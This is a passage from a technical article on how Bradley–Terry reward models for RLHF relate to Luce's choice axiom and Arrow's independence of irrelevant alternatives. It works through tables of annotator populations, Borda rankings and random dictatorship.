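Typical data for reward models are sparser still. According to Sun and colleagues, a given response is usually compared only once, so *N* responses yield *N*/2 comparisons. These contain no cycles, so the product rule cannot be checked directly for any prompt. A reward model may still fit badly, because it has to score similar responses in similar ways. Chatbot Arena is a much better place to test the rule, because it has 1.7 million comparisons among only 130 language models, according to figures cited by Sun and colleagues.

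Even perfect agreement with the product rule would not settle what people choose from a menu of three. Here are two populations of six people, each of whom always picks the option they rank highest on the menu:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| People who rank *a b c* | 1 | 2 |
| People who rank *a c b* | 1 | 2 |
| People who rank *b a c* | 2 | 0 |
| People who rank *c a b* | 2 | 0 |
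| People who rank *b c a* | 0 | 1 |
| People who rank *c b a* | 0 | 1 |
| Prefer *a* to *b* | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Prefer *a* to *c* | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Prefer *b* to *c* | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Choose *a*, *b*, *c* from the full menu | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 1, 1 |

The pairwise results are the same in both populations, and they obey the product rule, since 2 = 2 × 1. Bradley–Terry fits them exactly, with *a* ahead of each of the other two options by log 2, or 0.69. Luce's formula predicts that half of the people will choose *a* from the full menu. In the first population, everyone ranks *a* either first or second, and only a third choose it. In the second, everyone ranks *a* either first or last, and two-thirds choose it. The pairwise data can't distinguish these populations from each other, or from one that obeys the axiom.

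Yellott proved a related result for models with independent noise. Some distributions other than the Gumbel reproduce the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly for every pair, but once the data include menus of three, only the Gumbel matches Luce's axiom. Yellott describes these other distributions as "not at all appealing", and they matter mainly because they prove that pairwise data do not determine the noise distribution. The two populations above are a more practical concern, because they require only that people's tastes follow a pattern.

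The claim that "Bradley–Terry assumes IIA" combines two assumptions. Applied to pairs, the model assumes the product rule, which pairwise data can refute. Extending the model with Luce's formula or Plackett–Luce adds the assumption that the odds of *a* over *b* stay the same when *c* is added to the menu. Nearly everyone extends it this way, which is natural given a set of scores, but a developer who only predicts pairwise choices does not rely on the second assumption.

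Testing the further assumption requires offering people larger menus, but not every possible menu. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm generalize the product rule to data with any mixture of menus. For example, suppose people choose from *a*, *b* and *c* together, and also compare each of the three with *d*. If *a* does better against *d* than *b* does, but more people choose *b* than *a* from the menu of three, no set of scores can explain both results. The test still needs a lot of data, because ratios of probabilities are difficult to estimate. According to Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2017), *On path independent stochastic choice*, Luce concluded in 1959 that a reliable test would take several thousand observations.

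### Why a mixture of Luce choosers is usually not a Luce chooser

Suppose that every annotator satisfies the axiom, but they don't all have the same scores. Half of them prefer short answers, and choose among a short, a medium and a long answer in the proportions 9 : 3 : 1. The other half prefer long answers, and choose in the proportions 1 : 3 : 9.

| Chosen from all three | Short | Medium | Long |
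|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who like short answers | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Annotators who like long answers | 8% | 23% | 69% |
| Everyone | 38.5% | 23% | 38.5% |

In pairwise comparisons, the two groups' preferences cancel out. The first group prefers short to medium 75% of the time and the second group 25% of the time, which averages to 50%. The other two pairs also average 50%. A Bradley–Terry model fits these figures perfectly by giving all three answers the same score. Luce's formula predicts that each will get a third of the choices, but the medium answer gets 23%. The odds of short over medium are even when those are the only two options, and 5 to 3 when the long answer is also available.

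The overall odds change because the long answer attracts mostly annotators who like long answers, so three-quarters of those who still pick the short or the medium answer are people who like short ones. The odds within each group stay the same, but adding the long answer changes how much each group counts toward the overall odds.

The product rule can also fail when the groups are uneven. If two-thirds of the annotators like short answers, short beats medium 58.3% of the time, medium beats long 58.3% of the time, and short beats long 63.3% of the time. Under the product rule, the first two figures would make the third 66.2%.

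A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons misses each pairwise figure by only about one percentage point. Its predictions for the full menu are much worse:

| Chosen from all three | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the fitted scores | 43.5% | 32.4% | 24.1% |
| Actual | 48.7% | 23.1% | 28.2% |

The medium answer is less popular than the long one, though the model predicts the opposite. A developer who checked the model only on held-out pairs would see almost nothing wrong.

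In the general formula, which Fang and colleagues give for mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, the pooled probability that *a* beats *b* is

Σ ωₕ σ(*r*ₕ(*a*) − *r*ₕ(*b*)),

where ωₕ is the share of group *h* and *r*ₕ its scores. This is an average of probabilities. Log-odds add up along a chain within each group, but the log-odds of an average generally do not.

A mixture of people with different, firm preferences can still satisfy the axiom. Combining the two six-person populations from the earlier table gives choice probabilities that satisfy it on every menu, although neither population does so alone. The population that Xu and colleagues describe also satisfies it, because its members' deviations are independent Gumbel draws. In the example with short and long answers, people who like long answers more than average like short ones less, so the deviations are not independent.

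The repeated labels that Saravanan and colleagues recommend would reveal the split. With equal groups, two annotators comparing the short and long answers disagree half the time, but one annotator asked twice changes their choice only 18% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues argue for three-way or otherwise richer feedback when annotators may belong to hidden groups, for similar reasons.

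*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score depends partly on the loss function and on which comparisons the developer collects. In the uneven example, the short answer scores 0.59 higher than the long one when the developer collects equal numbers of all three comparisons. If the developer never compares those two directly, the gap is 0.67, even though the annotators and their tastes are the same.

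## Why do the two conditions share a name, and is there a real link?

Arrow's IIA and Luce's choice axiom share a name because economists and psychologists in the 1950s used one phrase for several versions of a similar idea. One version concerns a single person who chooses from different menus without randomness. Most people mean this version when they explain "independence of irrelevant alternatives" informally, and it has a precise mathematical link to Luce's axiom. Arrow also worked on it, but his theorem uses a different condition.

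### One chooser, different menus

In a well-known story, perhaps apocryphal, a waitress offers the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser apple or blueberry pie. He orders apple. She comes back to say there is also cherry, and he replies that in that case he will have blueberry.

Morgenbesser violates contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu is still chosen from any smaller menu drawn from it that contains the option. Formally, *C*(*A*) is the set of options a person is willing to choose from menu *A*, which may contain several options if the person is indifferent between them. If *a* is in *C*(*A*), and *B* is a smaller menu of options from *A* that includes *a*, then *a* must be in *C*(*B*). Morgenbesser chooses blueberry from all three pies, so he should also be willing to choose it when there is no cherry. Economists also call the condition Sen's alpha,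 after Amartya Sen, or Chernoff's condition, after the statistician Herman Chernoff.

Morgenbesser violates Luce's axiom as well, since his probability of choosing blueberry over apple goes from 0 to 1 when the waitress mentions cherry. But the story has no bearing on Arrow's IIA, because it involves only one person, whose tastes need not have changed, and no rule for combining rankings.

Chernoff had a practical reason to care about menus. In 1954 he was examining criteria for decisions under uncertainty, including one that tells people to minimize their largest possible regret. Regret is the difference between what someone gets and the most they could have got in the same circumstances. Suppose a farmer uses this criterion to choose a crop:

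| Crop | Profit in a wet year | Profit in a dry year | Largest regret if only *a* and *b* are available | Largest regret if all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| *b* | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *c* | 7 | 0 | – | 10 |

When only crops *a* and *b* are available, the farmer plants *a*. When a merchant starts selling seed for *c*, the farmer switches to *b*. Crop *c* is never worth planting by this criterion, but it raises the profit the farmer could have made in a wet year, which makes *a* look worse. Chernoff considered this kind of reversal a serious objection to the criterion.

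Not every reversal is a mistake, however. Sen's example is a polite guest who won't take the last apple from a basket. The guest takes nothing when there is one apple, but takes an apple when there are two, because it is no longer the last. Holliday and Pacuit quote Sen's view that violations can be "easily understandable when the external context is spelled out".

### How the name spread

Contraction consistency entered economics through the theory of bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash treated bargaining as a game between two people who can both gain from an agreement. He assumed that if they would reach a certain agreement, they would still reach it if some of the other possibilities were removed. For instance, two partners who would split their profits equally should still do so after learning that neither may legally take more than 80%. This is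 contraction consistency for a chooser who always chooses exactly one option. Nash didn't name the assumption, but later writers called it independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Nash defended his condition by arguing that an agreement on *x* should be easier to reach from the smaller set, because it is "of lesser restrictiveness". In *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, Peters and Wakker (1991) suggest that he was treating the bargainers as a single decision-maker with its own preference. To settle on *x*, the pair must prefer it to everything else available, and a smaller set requires fewer such comparisons. Peters and Wakker prove that a pair's choices satisfy Nash's condition exactly when some preference relation accounts for all of them in this way.

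Nash's condition involves a group, as Arrow's does, but it concerns changes in the menu. The set of possible agreements shrinks while the bargainers' preferences stay the same.

Arrow was writing at the same time about how whole societies choose. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), begins with the two main methods in a capitalist democracy, voting and the market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the wording of the condition from his 1951 book, which differs from the version now in common use. Arrow referred to a set *S* of feasible options as an "environment", and required that if everyone ranks the options in *S* the same way in two profiles, society must choose the same options from *S* in both. This is equivalent to the pairwise version for any rule that never produces cycles, as Holliday and Pacuit prove. But it sounds more like a condition on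 menus, and it is easy to overlook that *S* stays the same throughout the comparison. (The idea is much older than the name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Iain McLean finds it in Condorcet's work of 1785.)

In 1954 the economists Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak gave Arrow's phrase a second meaning by using it for a menu condition like Chernoff's. Luce added a third with his axiom, which appeared in a 1957 report and a 1959 book. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that he compared it with Arrow's principle in both.

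### Did Arrow confuse the conditions himself?

Arrow illustrated his condition with an election in which a candidate dies after people have voted. He thought officials should count the ballots after "blotting out completely the dead candidate's name". Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day.

In this story, however, a candidate disappears and nobody's preferences change. Several critics took this as evidence that Arrow had confused his condition with one about menus. Holliday and Pacuit cite Bengt Hansson (1973), Paramesh Ray (1973) and Kotaro Suzumura (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that the example seems not to illustrate Arrow's condition. A suitable example would involve two elections with the same candidates, in which each voter ranks the survivors the same way in both but has a different opinion of the candidate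 who dies. Arrow's IIA requires the same survivor to win both.

Holliday and Pacuit accept that the story doesn't support Arrow's IIA, but they deny that it supports contraction consistency either. They argue that it supports, at most, removing a dead candidate from the ballots and counting the reduced ballots, which officials can do with any voting rule. Officials who recalculate the Borda count without the dead candidate do exactly what Arrow recommends, even though the Borda count violates Arrow's IIA and, on reduced ballots, contraction consistency too.

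They suggest that Arrow was relying on the variable-candidate version of IIA. His formal definitions cover only the global method, but he seems to have wanted it to agree with a recount of reduced ballots, which only that version guarantees. His Borda example with four options supports this reading. The tie he described appears only on a recount, so he must have been comparing a four-candidate election with a three-candidate one, which his official framework doesn't allow.

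Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman also defended Arrow in 1991. Holliday and Pacuit discuss an interpretation connected with Bordes and Tideman's article, in which the options are all the people who could conceivably hold the office, possibly millions, and the environment is the list of names on the ballot. Changing the candidates then changes the environment but not the options. Holliday and Pacuit object that a voting rule can use only the ballots, not voters' opinions of people who aren't on them.

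The variable-candidate reading explains both of Arrow's examples well, so he probably left some assumptions unstated rather than confusing his condition with contraction consistency. His theorem holds under either explanation.

The critics were right, though, that the conditions are distinct. If officials recount reduced ballots, neither contraction consistency nor fixed-candidate IIA implies the other:

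- The rule that copies Ann's ranking of three options and Bob's ranking of four satisfies fixed-candidate IIA. But Bob's favorite can win among four and then lose to Ann's favorite after another option drops out, which violates contraction consistency.
- Holliday and Pacuit describe a rule under which *a* defeats *b* only if everyone prefers *a* to *b* and there is some third option that a majority ranks below *a* but not below *b*. If everyone ranks the options *a c b*, then *a* defeats *b*. If everyone ranks them *a b c*, it doesn't, although nobody has changed their mind about *a* against *b*. This violates Arrow's IIA. But removing options can only remove defeats, so an undefeated option stays undefeated, as contraction consistency requires.

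Variable-candidate IIA implies contraction consistency. If the verdict on each pair does not depend on which other options are present, an undefeated option stays undefeated when other options are removed. This may be partly why people treat the conditions as interchangeable.

Contraction consistency is already a demanding condition for a voting method. No method that follows the majority whenever there are two candidates can satisfy it, because in a majority cycle of three candidates, whoever wins would lose to one of the others in a two-way contest.

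### Luce's claim and Ray's objection

Looking back in 1977 on twenty years of work on his axiom, Luce called it "a natural probabilistic formulation of K. J. Arrow's famed principle". Ray had concluded the opposite in a 1973 article comparing Arrow's condition with others of the same name. He wrote that Luce's condition "falls in a different category altogether", because it concerns probabilistic choices.

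If "Arrow's principle" means the condition in Arrow's theorem, Ray was right to separate the two, but the main difference is in what they compare, not in probability. Arrow's IIA compares different profiles on the same menu, whereas Luce's axiom compares different menus. This difference remains even if Arrow's IIA is made probabilistic. Suppose each person has choice probabilities instead of a ranking, and a procedure combines them into choice probabilities for the group. A natural counterpart of Arrow's IIA would be that if everyone's probabilities for *a* against *b* are the same in two profiles, the group's must be too.

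In work from the mid-1980s, Pattanaik and Barrett use both conditions in a single model. They assume that individuals and the group choose according to Luce's axiom. They separately assume that the group's procedure satisfies a probabilistic counterpart of Arrow's IIA. If Luce's axiom were that counterpart, they would not have needed the second assumption.

Luce's claim is much more plausible if it refers to menus. Suppose someone always chooses *a* from menu *A*, so that *p*(*a*, *A*) = 1. For a shorter menu *B* that includes *a*, Luce's axiom gives

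1 = *p*(*a*, *B*) · *p*(*B*, *A*).

Neither probability can exceed 1, so both must equal 1, and the person always chooses *a* from *B* as well. This is Nash's condition. Peters and Wakker list Luce's condition among several that are equivalent to Nash's in their setting, where the chooser always picks exactly one option. It is harder to say what happens when choices are random.

### The weak axiom and Arrow's work on choice

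The answer involves a slightly stronger condition than contraction consistency, called the weak axiom of revealed preference. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study what consumers' purchases reveal about their preferences. Arrow restated it for menus: if *B* is a shorter menu drawn from *A*, and at least one option in *C*(*A*) is also in *B*, then

*C*(*B*) = *C*(*A*) ∩ *B*.

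If a menu is shortened and some of the options a person was willing to choose remain on it, the person is still willing to choose those options and no others.

If some of the chosen options remain after the set of options shrinks, contraction consistency requires that they still be acceptable. The weak axiom also requires that no other option become acceptable. Suppose someone would choose only *a* from *a*, *b* and *c*, but would be equally happy with *a* or *b* if *c* were missing. These choices satisfy contraction consistency but violate the weak axiom.

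In 1959 Arrow proved that if a person faces every finite menu, their choices satisfy the weak axiom exactly when they rank the options, possibly with ties, and always choose from the top of the ranking. To see why there can't be a cycle, suppose the person chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. Whichever option they choose from all three, they would reject it for one of the others in a menu of two, which already violates contraction consistency.

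The proof relies on the menu of three. In bargaining theory, where only sets of agreements with certain shapes are allowed, Peters and Wakker construct a cycle of four agreements that is compatible with Nash's condition. Their example has only two bargainers, who never settle for an agreement that both could improve on.

### Luce's axiom as a probabilistic weak axiom

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues connect Luce's axiom with the weak axiom by letting *C*(*A*) be the set of options that have a positive probability on menu *A*. They prove that choice probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom if and only if two requirements hold:

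- The sets *C*(*A*) satisfy the weak axiom, so they contain the options that some consistent preference ranks best.
- For any option *a* that is on the shorter menu *B* and in *C*(*A*), *p*(*a*, *B*) = *p*(*a*, *A*) / *p*(*B*, *A*). This is the ordinary formula for conditional probability.

The person behaves as though they first discarded all but the best options and then broke the tie at random. The probabilities of the best options follow Luce's formula, with the sum taken only over *C*(*A*), and every other option has probability 0.

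Suppose an annotator never chooses a false answer over a true one. Answers *a* and *b* are true, *c* and *d* are false, and the annotator's only preference within each pair is a tendency to favor one style. The scores are log 2 = 0.69 for *a*, 0 for *b*, log 3 = 1.10 for *c* and 0 for *d*.

| Menu | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| *a*, *c*, *d* | 100% | – | 0% | 0% |
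| *c*, *d* | – | – | 75% | 25% |

These probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom on every menu. The annotator never chooses *c* over *a*, even though *c* has the higher score, because the scores only break ties. The familiar version of Luce's formula requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, so it cannot describe this annotator. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider that requirement too restrictive because it can force a model to allow clearly inferior choices.

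Luce's axiom implies both requirements. If a shorter menu *B* includes at least one option with a positive probability on *A*, then *p*(*B*, *A*) > 0. By Luce's axiom, *p*(*a*, *A*) = *p*(*a*, *B*) · *p*(*B*, *A*) for every option *a* in *B*. So *a* has a positive probability on *A* exactly when it has one on *B*, which is the weak axiom. Dividing both sides by *p*(*B*, *A*) gives the formula for conditional probability.

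The other direction has three cases. If *a* has positive probability on *A*, rearranging the conditional probability formula gives Luce's axiom. If *a* has zero probability on *A* but some other option in *B* has positive probability on *A*, the weak axiom implies that *a* also has zero probability on *B*, so both sides of Luce's equation are 0. If every option in *B* has zero probability on *A*, both sides are again 0.

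To obtain the scores, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use Arrow's 1959 result to sort the options into tiers of equally good ones. They then pick a reference option in each tier and base the scores on the odds of choosing each option in the tier over it, as in Luce's original theorem.

The conditional probability requirement already implies the weak axiom, although they describe it as weaker than Luce's axiom when taken alone. When *B* keeps some of the options in *C*(*A*), the formula gives those options probabilities that sum to 1 on *B*, so any other option in *B* has probability 0. The two requirements are therefore better understood as aspects of Luce's axiom than as independent halves of it.

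The theorem assumes that every finite menu has choice probabilities. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give a test that works for any mixture of menus and also allows probabilities of zero.

### What the theorem vindicates

The theorem supports Luce's claim if "Arrow's principle" means the weak axiom, as it does for Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, who cite Arrow's statements of it in 1948 and 1959. It does not connect Luce's axiom with the condition in Arrow's impossibility theorem, because its choice probabilities belong to one chooser, or to a population treated as one, and it does not describe how they should change if people change their minds. Arrow's two ideas are easy to confuse partly because he developed them together. The 1948 paper is titled *The Possibility of a Universal Social Welfare Function*, and a social welfare function is an aggregation rule.

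Even the link with the weak axiom is nearly trivial for a typical reward model. Bradley–Terry and its usual extension to longer menus give every response a positive probability of being chosen, so *C*(*A*) is always the whole menu. The weak axiom then holds automatically, as it would for someone indifferent between all the options. In this case, Luce's axiom constrains the model only through the formula for conditional probability.

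There are two ways to get a more informative connection. One is to let the noise in people's choices shrink. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start with a utility *u*(*a*) for each option and add Gumbel noise multiplied by a noise level λ, with a separate bias α(*a*) in the noise for each option. The odds of *a* over *b* are then

exp[(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)) / λ + α(*a*) − α(*b*)].

Suppose the true answers in the example have a utility one point higher than the false ones, and the biases equal the scores given earlier. The odds of *a* over *c* are about 1.8 to 1 when λ is 1, and about 14,700 to 1 when λ is 0.1. The odds of *a* over *b* are 2 to 1 whatever the value of λ. As λ approaches 0, the person's choices approach those in the table. A chooser with a little noise therefore nearly follows a consistent ranking, with the biases mattering only for ties.

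The other way is to look at the most likely option on each menu. Under Luce's formula this is always the option with the highest score, so the most likely choices satisfy the weak axiom even when every option has some chance of being chosen. But the most likely choices can also satisfy the weak axiom when the probabilities violate Luce's axiom. For example, one diner violated Luce's axiom because the sandwich, chosen half the time, mostly replaced salad. If this diner also chooses the sandwich more often than not against soup alone and against salad alone, the most likely choices follow a consistent ranking of sandwich, then soup, then salad.

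## Can a rule satisfy one condition and not the other?

Arrow's IIA constrains aggregation rules and Luce's choice axiom constrains choice probabilities, so comparing them directly requires an object to which both apply. One such object is a rule that takes a profile of everyone's rankings and gives, for every menu, the probability that society chooses each available option. Peleg and Pattanaik (1986) study rules of this kind in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*.

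Such a rule satisfies Luce's axiom if, at every profile, the odds of *a* over *b* are the same on every menu that contains both. For Arrow's IIA, we compare the rule's choices from the menu of *a* and *b* at two profiles in which everyone ranks *a* against *b* the same way. We can then ask for either of two things:

- **Order version:** the rule favors the same option in both profiles, or favors neither in both.
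- **Odds version:** the odds of *a* over *b* are exactly the same in both profiles.

The order version is the condition in Arrow's theorem, and the odds version is stricter. A rule that chose *a* over *b* 60% of the time at one profile and 90% at the other would violate the odds version but not the order version.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model satisfies Luce's axiom but violates both versions of Arrow's IIA. The reverse is true of choosing a randomly selected person's favorite.

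### Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options by Borda score

To treat fitting as a rule, suppose the developer has unlimited labels, compares every pair equally often, and lets each option have any score at all. Write P(*a* ≻ *b*) for the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*. The loss for this pair is

−P(*a* ≻ *b*) log σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) − P(*b* ≻ *a*) log σ(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)).

If we raise *r*(*a*) slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) − P(*a* ≻ *b*), which is the model's prediction minus the true share. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out over all of *a*'s rivals:

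Σ σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) = Σ P(*a* ≻ *b*),

where both sums run over every option *b* other than *a*. The right-hand side is *a*'s Borda score multiplied by the number of rivals. So the fitted model predicts the correct total number of wins for each option, although it may be wrong about individual pairs.

The ranking follows in one more step. Add ½ to both sides. Since σ(0) = ½, we can treat the extra ½ on the left as a contest between *a* and itself, and the left-hand side becomes *f*(*r*(*a*)), where

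*f*(*t*) = Σ σ(*t* − *r*(*b*))

and the sum now includes every option. This function is the same for all the options, and it always increases with *t*. An option therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues prove this more generally, allowing some options to appear in comparisons more often than others and so count for more in the other options' Borda scores. They describe the history of the result as long and fragmented. Zermelo's work already contains the equation that sets predicted wins equal to actual wins. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed the true probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. Lowell Bruce Anderson and three coauthors stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw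 and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the theorem to any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example. Another is the criterion for the comparison, since some datasets combine labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. A single annotator who switched between these criteria would produce the same kind of data as two people who disagree, and the fitted scores would combine the criteria by Borda score.

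The loss may have no minimum at finite scores. For example, if everyone prefers *a* to every other option, raising *a*'s score always reduces the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores. The theorem still holds because the penalty adds a multiple of *t* to *f*(*t*), and the sum still increases with *t*.

Assuming that each option can have any score is a bigger idealization. A real reward model calculates all its scores with one network, so changing one score usually changes others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Ge and colleagues that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank *b* above *a* even when every annotator prefers *a*. The Borda count never does this, so a real reward model may depart from the Borda ranking, though its predictions will still satisfy Luce's axiom.

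### The order of red and blue reverses

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the Borda result with five people who rank the colors red (R), green (G) and blue (B). Two rank them R, G, B and three rank them B, R, G. If red and blue were the only colors, blue would win by three votes to two, and its fitted score would be 0.41 higher than red's. With green included, red ranks first.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues define IIA as a condition on two profiles of the same options, but this demonstration adds an option, so it tests the variable-candidate version. To test the original condition, keep all three colors and suppose that the three people who rank blue first change their minds about red and green:

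| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank | R G B | R G B |
| Three people rank | B R G | B G R |
| Prefer R to B | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Borda points for R, B, G | 7, 6, 2 | 4, 6, 5 |
| Fitted score of R | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| Fitted score of B | 0 | 0.27 |
| Fitted score of G | −1.24 | 0 |

The scores come from the equation for predicted and actual wins. In profile 1, two-fifths of the people prefer red to blue and all of them prefer red to green, so red's total is 1.4. Green's total is 0.4, from blue alone. With blue's score set to 0, the equations are

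σ(*r*(R)) + σ(*r*(R) − *r*(G)) = 1.4,

σ(*r*(G)) + σ(*r*(G) − *r*(R)) = 0.4.

The solution is *r*(R) = 0.31 and *r*(G) = −1.24. In profile 2, the totals are 1.2 for blue, 1 for green and 0.8 for red, and both the totals and the scores are evenly spaced.

Bradley–Terry fitting puts red ahead of blue by 0.31 in profile 1 and behind it by 0.54 in profile 2, even though nobody has changed their preference between the two. Red falls because it loses three wins over green, while blue's total wins stay the same. Bradley–Terry fitting therefore violates the order version of Arrow's IIA, and so the odds version too.

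Each fit nevertheless satisfies Luce's axiom exactly:

| Predicted by the fitted model | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R chosen from R and B | 57.6% | 36.7% |
| R, B, G chosen from all three | 51.3%, 37.8%, 10.9% | 24.8%, 42.7%, 32.5% |
| Odds of R over B, on either menu | 1.36 | 0.58 |

Within either column, the odds of red over blue are the same whether or not green is on the menu, but they differ between the columns because people's opinions of green differ.

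The true share of people who prefer red to blue is 40% in both profiles, and neither column gives that figure. In profile 1, the model is wrong by 17.6 percentage points on all three pairs. With three options, the errors are always the same size, because each option appears in only two pairs and its errors in those two pairs must cancel. In profile 2, the errors are about three points, and the model ranks every pair as the majority does.

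If β is 10, tuning would multiply the odds of producing red rather than blue by about 21 after profile 1 and divide them by about 228 after profile 2.

The three people whose favorite is blue also do better in profile 2. If their true rankings are those in profile 1, they can put blue on top by pretending to like red least. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators for a reward model can have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

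Maskin's weaker condition allows this reversal, because three people have moved green between blue and red. But the condition protects only the order of two options, not the size of the gap between their scores. Suppose 60% of people rank *a* immediately above *b* and the other 40% rank *b* immediately above *a*. If half of each group puts *c* first and the other half puts it last, the fitted gap between *a* and *b* is 0.27. As the share of people who put *c* last approaches 100%, the gap approaches 0.41, even though nobody ranks *c* between *a* and *b* in either case.

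Taking a majority vote on each pair before training does not solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent developers do this, treating the minority labels as noise. The fit then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. This would rank blue above red in both profiles, but it also violates Arrow's IIA. When three options form a majority cycle, they all tie, and one person's change of mind about *a* and *c* can break the tie between *a* and *b*.

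### Choosing a random person's favorite

Random dictatorship picks a person at random and chooses that person's favorite option on the menu. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for the full set of options, where each option's probability is the share of people who rank it first. We can apply it to any menu by ignoring the missing options in each person's ranking.

On a menu of *a* and *b*, this rule chooses *a* with probability equal to the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*. Other options can't affect that share, so the rule satisfies even the odds version of Arrow's IIA. In both profiles with colors, it chooses red over blue 40% of the time.

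It violates Luce's axiom, however. In an example from Xu and colleagues, three messages guess someone's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". With strict rankings, a population of four is enough to reproduce their figures:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | dog, cat, feline |
| 2 | dog, feline, cat |
| 3 | cat, feline, dog |
| 4 | feline, cat, dog |

On a menu of "dog" and "cat", the rule chooses each half the time. When "feline" is also available, it chooses "dog" half the time and "cat" and "feline" a quarter of the time each. The odds of "dog" over "cat" rise from 1 to 2, which violates Luce's choice axiom. The rule chooses each option half the time on every menu of two, and a Bradley–Terry model fits those shares perfectly, so the violation appears only on the menu of three.

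With other profiles, random dictatorship also breaks the product rule. In profile 1, the odds of red over blue are 2 to 3 and the odds of blue over green are 3 to 2. The product rule would make red and green equally likely, but random dictatorship always chooses red over green because everyone prefers red.

Random dictatorship is a natural example because of a result by Peleg and Pattanaik. They consider rules that satisfy a probabilistic counterpart of Arrow's IIA, never choose an option if everyone prefers some other option on the menu, and never give an option a higher probability when the menu grows (a property economists call regularity). They prove that any such rule distributes power almost exactly as a weighted random dictatorship does, where each person has a fixed chance of making the decision, but these chances may be unequal.

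If at least two people have some chance of deciding, the rule violates Luce's axiom. Suppose Ann and Bob each decide half the time. Ann ranks the options *a b c* and Bob ranks them *c b a*. From a menu of *a* and *b*, the rule chooses *b* half the time, when Bob decides. From the full menu, it never chooses *b*. Luce's axiom requires the probability of choosing *b* from the full menu to be ¼, which is the probability of choosing *b* from the shorter menu (½) times the probability of choosing *a* or *b* from the full menu (½).

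A developer can't obtain random dictatorship from pairwise labels alone. Kim and colleagues prove this by observing that two populations can have identical pairwise shares but different shares of first choices, as the two six-person populations described earlier do. No calculation from the pairwise shares could return the correct probability for both.

### Why hardly any rule satisfies both

Suppose there are at least three options, people may rank them in any way, and a rule gives every option on a menu some chance of being chosen. If the rule satisfies both Luce's axiom and the odds version of Arrow's IIA, the odds between any two options must be the same at every profile of rankings, so its choice probabilities don't depend on anyone's preferences.

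The proof is short. Consider only the profiles in which everyone ranks *b* last.

1. Everyone prefers *a* to *b* in all of these profiles, so by Arrow's IIA the log-odds of *a* over *b* are the same in all of them.
2. Everyone prefers *c* to *b* in all of them, so the log-odds of *b* over *c* are also the same throughout.
3. By Luce's axiom, the log-odds of *a* over *c* are the sum of these two figures. They are therefore the same throughout as well.
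4. People can still rank *a* against *c* in any way while ranking *b* last, so these profiles include every possible pattern of preferences between *a* and *c*. By Arrow's IIA, any other profile with the same pattern has the same log-odds. The log-odds of *a* over *c* are therefore the same at every profile.

The labels *a*, *b* and *c* could stand for any three options, so the conclusion holds for every pair.

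For example, suppose a rule treats all options alike and gives odds of 9 to 1 whenever everyone agrees. If everyone ranks *b* last, the odds of *a* over *b* are 9 and the odds of *b* over *c* are 1/9. Their product is 1, so the odds of *a* over *c* are even, however people rank those two. But if everyone also prefers *a* to *c*, those odds should be 9 to 1.

A rule can still satisfy both conditions by giving each option a fixed score before anyone votes, as an equal-chance lottery does. This is the probabilistic equivalent of ranking the options alphabetically. Considering only menus of two doesn't help either, because step 3 uses only the product rule.

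The requirement that every option have some chance is essential, because a rule that always chooses Ann's favorite satisfies both conditions by giving that option a probability of 1 and the rest 0. The general form of Luce's axiom that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study allows this, but Bradley–Terry doesn't, because finite scores never produce a probability of 0 or 1.

The result also depends on the odds version of Arrow's IIA. Suppose a rule scores Ann's first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0, then applies Luce's formula with weights of e raised to each score. The rule satisfies Luce's axiom and gives every option some chance. It also satisfies the order version, because it always favors whichever of two options Ann prefers. But it violates the odds version, because if Ann prefers *a* to *c*, the odds of *a* over *c* are about 7.4 to 1 when she ranks *b* between them and about 2.7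 to 1 otherwise.

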